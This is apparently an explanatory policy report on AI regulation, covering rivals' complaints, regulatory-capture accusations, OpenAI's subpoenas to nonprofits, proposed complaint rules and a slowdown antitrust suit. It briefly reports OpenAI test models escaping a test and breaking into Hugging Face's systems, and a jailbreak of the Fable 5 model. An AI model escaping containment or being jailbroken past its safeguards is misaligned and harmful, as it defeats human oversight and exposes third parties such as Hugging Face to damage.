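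| State officials | OpenAI's treatment of users | Documents obtained by subpoena | Four months from the subpoena to a group lawsuit, if they are connected | A pending lawsuit |
| A victim's announcement, then OpenAI's | Models escaping a test | System records | Under three weeks to a state inquiry, 12 to a federal reporting order | Subpoenas; voluntary practices |
| A rival's public disclosure | The same failure at Anthropic | Anthropic's test records | Nine days | Anthropic contacted the organisations affected |
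| A test by agreement | How released models behave | Test results, with replies | About two months | Published findings |
| Criticism by rivals' staff | A missing safety report | Its absence | Six weeks | A model card |
| A rival's report to the government | A jailbreak of Fable 5 | A working technique | One day | An 18-day shutdown |

The government did not respond faster to more serious incidents. It shut down Fable 5 within a day over a flaw that outside experts considered minor, but took 12 weeks to demand incident reports after models broke into Hugging Face. This is partly because Fable 5 was on sale and could be shut down, whereas the Hugging Face attack was over by the time officials learned who was behind it.

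The evidence came from those with direct access to it. The Raines had their son's conversations, and Hugging Face could examine its own systems. The same is true of corporate fraud, which employees expose far more often than competitors do.

Remedies also differed in how many companies they affected. The FTC sent its chatbot questions to seven companies, and the October reporting order applies to every AI developer, so neither gave any competitor much of an advantage. The Fable 5 order took one company's newest models off the market while its competitors' models stayed on sale.

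## How has the charge of commercial motive been used in AI policy?

For years, critics have accused companies that ask for AI safety rules of wanting them in order to shut out competitors. They usually call this *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. The accusation fits the history of California's AI laws poorly, since most of the largest developers opposed or tried to soften them, but it fits some of the industry's own 2026 proposals better. OpenAI has also voiced a similar suspicion about nonprofits that criticised it, but has produced little evidence for it.

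### The charge in its strongest forms

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists into the AI debate in June 2023. He cast sincere safety campaigners as the Baptists and large AI companies as the bootleggers. "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel," he said on a podcast quoted in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’* (Confino, 2023). He compared AI regulation to the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. He said the big banks' lobbyists helped write that law and the same banks still dominate. He expected AI rules to be worse because they would also protect big companies from open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

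Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, declined to name the companies he meant. He had a commercial interest in the question too, because he sat on the board of Meta, which released its own models for download.

Yandle made the argument himself in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. OpenAI's Sam Altman had told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license powerful AI systems. Yandle accepted that Altman might be sincere ("who can know?") but pointed out that a company that helps set everybody's standards gets a head start. He also worried about "sandboxes", where companies try out new products alongside regulators. He thought companies would lose their reason to attempt anything radically new there because competitors can see what they are developing. Congress has not created the licensing agency, so his prediction is untested.

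The economic case rests on compliance costs that are about the same for every company. Suppose a rule costs any developer $5 million a year in lawyers, testing and paperwork. That is 10% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 million a year and 0.1% for one that brings in $5 billion. In *The Precautionary Empire*, an Andreessen Horowitz essay, McCune (2025) argues that Dodd-Frank worked this way and notes that more than 1,000 community banks have closed since Congress passed it. But the number of American banks had already fallen by more than half in the 25 years before the law, so Dodd-Frank can explain only part of the decline.

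Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that lawmakers who don't understand a technology have to ask the companies that do. The companies describe their own internal practices as best practice, and competitors who work differently then struggle to comply. This version of the argument doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. Dickinson's example is California's 2018 privacy law, which he says the industry tried to shape instead of block. He concedes that the law expanded users' rights.

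### The charge reaches the White House

By 2025, government officials were accusing AI companies of commercial motives. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that February that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In October David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups.

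That last claim is hard to sustain. McCune counted more than 1,000 AI bills across the states and Congress, and the state laws that Dickinson lists deal mostly with deepfakes, manipulative website design, data sharing and automated hiring decisions. Anthropic had campaigned mainly on catastrophic risks from the most capable models, which only a small share of those bills address.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the accusation "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a rebuttal, and Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and Microsoft board member, defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei's main factual point was that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had endorsed, exempted companies with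 less than $500 million in annual revenue.

The charge of commercial motive suited an administration that wanted fewer state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. Yet the administration later shut down Fable 5 over a safety flaw.

### Who lobbied for and against the laws

If safety rules mainly protected the biggest AI companies, those companies should have supported them. The table sets out their positions on three laws.

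| Law | Whom it binds | Companies in favour | Companies that resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | Developers of models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train, and of some costly adaptations | Elon Musk, who owned xAI; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with the heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue | Anthropic | Technology trade groups; OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or EU rules to count instead |
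| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of such models, with the strictest duties presumed to apply above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the voluntary code for complying with it | OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Aleph Alpha sought narrower rules; Meta refused to sign the code |

SB 1047 would have made developers liable if people used their models to cause severe harm. Taipei Times (2024) reported that many technology companies, including OpenAI, fiercely opposed it and said Congress should handle the matter. Anthropic first asked for a weaker bill that would not allow lawsuits over a developer's poor precautions before any harm had occurred. After lawmakers accepted several of its changes, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The companies that supported the bill, Anthropic and xAI, were much smaller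 than Google or Meta and so had smaller market positions to protect.

The thresholds also undercut much of the argument about fixed costs. At SB 53's revenue threshold, the hypothetical $5 million burden would be 1% of a company's revenue, and smaller companies would avoid most of it. McCune's claim that some versions of SB 1047 would have affected hobbyists and research labs has some basis, because early drafts also covered models that performed as well as the largest ones, but the final bill set a cost threshold. The final bill also did not ban open-source models, as McCune claims it did, though a developer could have remained responsible for what others did with a published model, which might have discouraged publication.

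Commercial self-interest could still have played a narrower role in support for SB 53. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already publishing most of the safety policies and test reports that the law requires, so complying costs more for a large competitor that wasn't, such as xAI. Anthropic may therefore have gained an advantage over other big companies, but there is little sign that the law protects any of them from startups.

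The charge fits the EU's law better, because the law's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, apply to companies of any size, although small ones get simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. But the leading AI developers didn't campaign for those rules. Large and small developers both sought lighter rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI lobbied against treating these models as high-risk, and in 2023 two small European developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, tried to exempt them from binding rules altogether.

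### Capture that produces weak rules

Researchers who study corporate influence on AI policy have mostly worried about the opposite problem, that companies will block or weaken regulation. In 2024 Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande published interviews with 17 AI policy experts, who were concerned mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. Fifteen said companies exerted influence by setting the agenda, and 13 mentioned lobbying and other advocacy. The interviews record what informed people believed before SB 1047's veto and the later fights over state laws. They don't measure how often companies got the policies they wanted.

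Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that safety language can help a company avoid regulation. Companies promise to add safeguards when tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and they describe those tests as rigorous. But they call the science of testing "nascent" when lawmakers propose binding rules. Anthropic told California in 2024 that this immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Officials then fund more research into testing, which makes the voluntary system look more credible. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters set small fires to control a large one.

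Some who make this charge do not argue that the safety measures are useless, and a young science can be a good reason for caution. Their evidence is mostly what companies said and how it might influence lawmakers. The clearest case of an actual effect involves open-source software. Google asked the EU in 2021 to keep it out of the AI Act, and the final law exempted much of it. The exemption helps small developers as well as Google, and it is the opposite of the ban Andreessen feared.

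Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) also found that the arguments most often used to justify capture were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Companies that oppose safety rules can therefore be accused of self-interest too. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticises Anthropic for asking too little. Amodei expects very powerful AI within a year or two, yet he supported starting with SB 53's light disclosure rules, and lawmakers took almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass even those.

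Sacks and these critics cannot both be right, since he says Anthropic wants rules harsh enough to crush competitors and they say it wants rules too mild to change anything. But a company could want a mild rule that matches what it already does. The rule would protect it from stricter laws and require few changes, while a few competitors would have to change their practices to comply.

### The standards that companies want to write

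The debate changed in 2026, when the leading developers began proposing their own standards. At a G7 meeting that summer, their executives suggested that governments share some oversight duties with the companies through a common system for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer if governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable.

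Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September, and that OpenAI called for US-led international technical standards nine days later. A bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would also let AI companies share information about threats without risking an antitrust case.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, answered Amodei within a day. Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* calls the big companies' plan "a cartel by any other name". In 2023 Gomez had called debates about human extinction an "absurd use of our time" (Mollman (2023), in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’*), but in the new essay he does not deny the danger. He writes that AI needs guardrails and asks who should write them and who should decide how fast the technology develops.

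Gomez's main parallel is the credit rating industry. In 1975 the SEC recognised three firms' ratings for use in its capital rules without publishing criteria for how others could qualify. Bond issuers paid these firms for their ratings. Twenty-five years later only three firms were recognised, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities that helped cause the 2008 crisis. Gomez leaves out that the SEC recognised several more firms in between, and that mergers brought the number back down to three, though the lack of published criteria was still a barrier. Yew and Judge use the same comparison to warn that testers who depend on AI companies may be too lenient, so it supports concerns about weak oversight as well as concerns about a cartel.

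This is the most persuasive form of the charge. An official can't answer it by pointing to a revenue threshold, because customers and insurers might demand that smaller companies meet the standards too. An agreement among competitors to slow down would also restrict output, as cartels do to raise prices. But the proposed antitrust exemption covers sharing information about threats, which is much narrower than agreeing on pace, so Gomez's argument is far weaker against it. Cohere also sells to banks, telecoms companies and defence ministries, so it would gain if its larger competitors lost influence over the rules.

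People with different politics have adopted parts of the argument. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models threaten their sales. That timing is suggestive, but Anthropic and OpenAI issued similar warnings years before those models threatened their sales.

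The American government's voluntary safety review also doesn't look like a barrier designed by the big closed developers. According to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the review apparently leaves out models with downloadable weights. If so, it burdens OpenAI and Anthropic but not many of the competitors they are said to be shutting out.

None of this settles whether the risks are real. Andreessen, Gomez and Altman all have money at stake, and so does nearly everyone else who knows the technology well. A more useful test is whether a company gives the same warning when doing so could hurt the company. OpenAI and Anthropic received subpoenas after disclosing their models' break-ins, which makes their warnings about models escaping control more credible but doesn't show that their preferred rules are right.

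### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI tried to find out whether competitors were secretly behind its critics. It demanded documents from outside groups through Musk's lawsuit over its plan to restructure. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas (*OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*, 2025). The recipients included the San Francisco Foundation, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), Encode, which campaigns on AI policy, and The Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee.

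OpenAI had some reason to ask whether competitors were funding advocacy groups. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Musk had given $10 million to another AI safety charity, the Future of Life Institute, in 2015. Competitors sometimes hide behind others, as Meta did in its campaign against TikTok. An OpenAI lawyer, Ann O'Leary, said the groups kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

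OpenAI's requests went well beyond funding. thezvi reports in *OpenAI #15* that OpenAI asked Encode for documents on any part Musk had played in founding it, and for its communications with Musk and with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. A sheriff's deputy delivered a second subpoena to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, this one in his own name. Calvin said it also covered his private messages about SB 53, which Encode was trying to get passed. OpenAI asked The Midas Project for all its communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups.

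Calvin said the documents about Musk and Zuckerberg did not exist. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that if OpenAI had asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish" (The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). Encode and CANI denied any ties to Musk or Meta, and The Decoder called the suspected link to Musk unsubstantiated. As far as is publicly known, no evidence of a link has emerged since.

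*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described the subpoenas as routine fact-finding. He said sheriffs' deputies often deliver such papers, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but only commented on how it should fit with other standards. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025) reports that some current and former OpenAI staff publicly criticised the tactic.

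### Do such inquiries find rivals or frighten critics?

Asking who funds a group is fair, and lying in reply to a subpoena is risky, so a narrow request about funding could expose a competitor's front group without much burden on an honest one. OpenAI learns little more about who is paying by demanding every conversation a group has had with journalists and lawmakers, but the demand requires a small group to hire lawyers and may make its sources reluctant to talk.

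The expense of dealing with these demands falls hardest on groups without a rich backer. Suppose 20 groups criticise a company, and a competitor secretly funds two of them. The company sends each group a demand that costs $50,000 to deal with. The competitor pays for its two groups, but half of the 18 independent groups can't afford it and stop criticising the company. That leaves 11 critics, so a search meant to remove hidden competitors from the debate has raised their groups' share of the critics from 10% to 18%.

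The subpoenas did not stop the groups that spoke out about them. California's governor signed SB 53 less than two months after Calvin received his, and Calvin and Johnston both drew far more attention to their complaints. But Johnston has said that the subpoena made it hard for The Midas Project to get insurance, which a small organisation may need to publish criticism of a large company. If the subpoenas led other critics not to start campaigns, there would be no record of it.

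## Which rules would make rivals' complaints more useful?

Officials can change what a complaint achieves, even though they cannot change why companies complain about each other. The two rules that would probably help most with AI would require a neutral laboratory to reproduce the reported problem before officials act, and to run the same test on competing products. Four other rules would help less, or only with particular kinds of complaint.

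### Six rules and what they cost

The simplest rule would require complainants to declare which competing products they sell, what stake they hold in the target, who is paying for the complaint and what remedy they want. The rule is meant to expose hidden sponsors, as Google would have been if the cloud providers' association CISPE had accepted its offer. American drug companies already have to name anyone who pays them to file a petition against a generic. Declaring an interest is easy, but publishing it could expose a start-up to retaliation from a company whose model it depends on. Telling only the enforcer avoids most of that risk. Officials would still have to avoid dismissing complaints because the complainant has an interest, since almost every rival has one.

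Replication guards against false claims and against true but trivial ones. Trivial claims are the bigger problem with jailbreaks, because a capable research team can nearly always find one. The laboratory would therefore need to judge how serious a flaw is as well as whether it exists, perhaps with a severity scale like the one Anthropic drafted.

Suppose that one report in ten describes a serious flaw and that testing each report takes three days. If officials take every reported product offline while they test, ten reports cause 30 days of outages. If they leave the products on sale, users are exposed to one serious flaw for three days. Taking products offline first is better only if a day of exposure to the serious flaw does more than ten times as much harm as a day's outage. That could easily be true of a flaw that lets people get help with biological weapons, but it is much less likely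 for ordinary software bugs.

Replication also doesn't work for events inside a company, such as the escape of OpenAI's test models. Officials checking an allegation like that need the power to demand records.

A right of reply matters because an official who has heard only the complainant may miss an obvious answer. The target should see the allegation and the evidence, though not necessarily the complainant's name. EU market surveillance law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority imposes a measure, with an exception for urgent cases. The AI Act extends this right to developers of general-purpose models. Ten days is too long when attackers are already using a flaw. A dishonest company could also use the time to alter its records, so officials who suspect this should secure the records before notifying the company.

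Even an accurate test can distort a market if officials apply it to only one company. They could instead test every comparable product, including the complainant's, and impose the same remedy on all that fail. A company would then gain nothing by reporting a weakness that its own product shares, and would have a reason to keep quiet about it. Officials can weaken this incentive by testing on a regular schedule whether or not anyone complains, because the tests could reveal the weakness anyway. Testing a dozen models instead of one takes more staff, and officials still have to decide which products are comparable.

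Penalties for knowingly false claims would probably help less than they seem to. Lying to a US federal agency about something material is already a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and most bad complaints are exaggerated, mistaken or trivial, not invented. In the hypothetical industry where rivals filed 52 complaints and 24 were sound, suppose that four of the other 28 were lies. A penalty that stopped all four would raise the sound share from 46% to 50%. If it also deterred four companies with sound complaints, the share would fall to 45%, and four real violations would go unreported. Small companies without in-house lawyers are the most likely to be deterred, so the law should punish only deliberate lies, and officials should say so clearly.

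The last rule would let an enforcer continue after a paid withdrawal, such as those Microsoft obtained from Sun and Novell. The European Commission already has that power. An enforcer could also keep all the evidence it has received and require the parties to disclose the terms of any private deal that ends a complaint. Disclosure has a precedent in the United States, where drug makers have had to send certain patent settlements with generic companies to the FTC and the Justice Department since 2003. Victims would bear part of the cost, because a target will pay them less for a withdrawal that doesn't end the case.

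### The Fable 5 order under these rules

The government issued its order a day after Amazon reported the jailbreak. Under a replication rule, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, would first have tried the technique on Fable 5 and found that it worked. CAISI would then have had to find out what an attacker gained from it, most quickly by giving the same code to models already on sale. Anthropic's later tests suggest that those models could do what Fable 5 did. CAISI could have made that comparison without Anthropic's cooperation, probably over a weekend.

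If CAISI had confirmed Anthropic's result, officials would have had little reason to do more than set a deadline for a fix. Even if they had taken the model offline during a three-day test, the outage would have been about 15 days shorter.

Equal treatment leads to a similar result. An order against every model that could do what Amazon reported would have covered OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own older models. No official is known to have proposed such an order.

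But the administration could have chosen a different test. It worried that a failed filter might release hacking abilities that weaker models lack, and a comparison based on the bugs in Amazon's report would not have tested for that. CAISI would have had to try the technique on much harder targets, which might have taken weeks. Under equal treatment, it would also have had to try the technique on any other model with similar abilities, if there was one. The two rules would not have determined which danger mattered, but they would have required officials to choose one and test for it before acting.

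The National Security Agency's worry about foreign organisations using Mythos did not come from Amazon, and neither rule would have dealt with it. If that was the main reason for the order, officials could have restricted Mythos 5 and left Fable 5 on sale.

### Who may complain under current AI law

The EU's AI Act lets competitors complain, though it promises them little in return. California's SB 53 gives them almost no formal role.

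| Provision | Who can use it | For what | What officials must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 85 | Any person or company | Any suspected breach of the Act, reported to a national market surveillance authority | Take the complaint into account under their own procedures |
| AI Act, Article 89 | Downstream providers, meaning companies that build AI systems on a model | A suspected breach by the developer of a general-purpose model, reported to the Commission's AI Office | Nothing specific |
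| AI Act, Article 90 | The Act's scientific panel of independent experts | A model that may pose a concrete risk across the EU or meet the test for systemic risk | Nothing automatic, but the Commission may open an assessment |
| SB 53 | Any member of the public | A critical safety incident, reported to California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing specific for the person reporting |

The three AI Act articles have applied since 2 August 2026. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them during the first year. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have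 until August 2027 to comply.

Article 85 does not require a legitimate interest, so competitors can easily file complaints. But it does not entitle them to a reasoned rejection like the one Laudamotion received in its antitrust case. This saves officials work but also makes it easier for them to ignore a sound complaint.

Article 89 is aimed at business customers, who can see whether a developer has supplied the technical documentation it owes them. Some of these customers are also rivals. Amazon, for example, develops its own models and has used Anthropic's in its Alexa assistant. The Act's definition of a downstream provider also includes companies that build on their own models, so a literal reading of Article 89 might let OpenAI, as the maker of ChatGPT, complain about Google's models. The AI Office may well read it more narrowly. Either way, the complaint must state the relevant facts,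 identify the provisions at issue and explain why the complainant thinks the developer broke them, which should discourage vague allegations.

A competitor cannot issue an alert under Article 90, but it can send evidence to the panel's experts, who must be independent of AI developers. If the experts check that evidence before issuing an alert, the panel would work much like the replication rule.

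SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under it, though a rival, like anyone else, can write to the attorney general. Large developers risk up to $1 million per violation if they fail to publish the required documents, report a critical safety incident or follow their own published safety framework. Because the cap is low, a rival has little to gain except the target's embarrassment. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers only what a developer says about its own models, so it would not punish a false accusation against a competitor.

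### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier models, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would displace stronger state laws. With powers like these, a regulator could run its own replications and compare competing products. CAISI can now do this fully only if developers cooperate.

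The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan House bill in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that this version required independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied with the developer's size. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, noted that it would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws alone but sets no binding federal safety standards. Under her version, a rival would struggle to point to a federal safety rule that a competitor had broken, and would have to persuade the regulator that the competitor's model was dangerous.

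Incident definitions matter for the same reason. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that a June draft preceding the FRONTIER Act, unlike the state definitions, did not require a critical safety incident to have caused actual harm. A broader definition lets officials hear about more near-misses.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That would give rivals a much stronger reason to object, since even a complaint that the regulator eventually rejected would keep a competing product off the market while it delayed approval. Brand-name drug companies have the same incentive to petition against generics, so Congress would probably need to add safeguards like the ones it wrote for those petitions.

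The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see internal testing that competitors cannot. The draft would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position could seek compensation without waiting for an enforcer. It would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

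### Working together instead of complaining

A company that finds a flaw in a rival's model can tell the rival with very little antitrust risk. The risk grows when competitors agree on what they will release and when.

On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that now makes Grok, in a federal court in California. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes the plaintiffs' allegation that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of their models, which would violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade. The plaintiffs say Amodei made the offer to slow down in his September essay on pacing the frontier, and that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind then endorsed it publicly. The complaint also alleges that company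 representatives had met regularly since July.

The plaintiffs have no internal documents, as Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, and they don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They rely partly on the companies' remarks about antitrust. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs treat this as evidence that the companies knew the risk and went ahead. Huamani (2026) writes in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object to companies slowing down individually.

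The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, since executives can endorse the same idea without committing their companies to hold back a model. They also have to show harm. They say subscribers pay the same price for products that improve more slowly. If a $20 subscription would have been worth $22 by spring without the agreement, the loss is $2 a month, but nobody can examine the better model because it was never built. The plaintiffs also concede in their complaint that the effect has not yet reached the products.

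The defendants' responses were due in mid-October, and the court scheduled its first case conference for 23 December. No ruling on the merits is known.

Competitors would be unlikely to bring a case like this, because a company outside a slowdown agreement gains time to catch up and a company inside it does not want to report itself. Officials who rely on rivals to report violations may therefore miss such an agreement.

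A bill that Schiff and Senator Jim Banks introduced in July would protect some joint safety work. Its supporters include Google, the campaign group Encode and Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The sponsors emphasise threat sharing in the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026). But the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) also exempts agreements to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI, if the companies first notify the Justice Department in writing. Aidan Gomez's charge that the big developers want a cartel therefore has more force against this bill than it would against one limited to threat sharing.

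Companies that rely on the bill's exemption must prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce defined security risks, such as model theft, help with weapons or loss of human control. Public endorsements like those in September would not protect a slowdown unless the companies had notified the department first. But the department does not have to approve the plan, and the bill's explicit ban on using the exemption for price-fixing, dividing markets or boycotts covers only information sharing, not agreements to delay. If the companies prove their purpose, the attorney general can get an injunction only by showing that the agreement would probably increase security risks overall, not just that it would harm competition.

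Senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Congress had not enacted one by the time of the lawsuit.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a statutory exemption, though many wanted guidance. One suggestion was the business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. One contributor doubted that safety could ever justify a loss of competition, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers*. In that 1978 case, the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. Hanley and Rao go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), calling the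 companies' request for an exemption a ruse.

A letter would probably be enough for threat sharing, where the antitrust risk is small. But a letter would not stop private lawsuits like the subscribers' case, so companies that want to agree on a delay have a better argument for a statute. Outsiders also most need to know the terms of that kind of agreement. The bill would keep the notices secret, so customers and excluded competitors could not use them to find grounds for complaint. Congress could require the department to publish the notices with dangerous details removed. It could also make any promise not to report a fellow participant unenforceable, since companies that meet regularly to discuss safety may prefer to keep each other's failures private.
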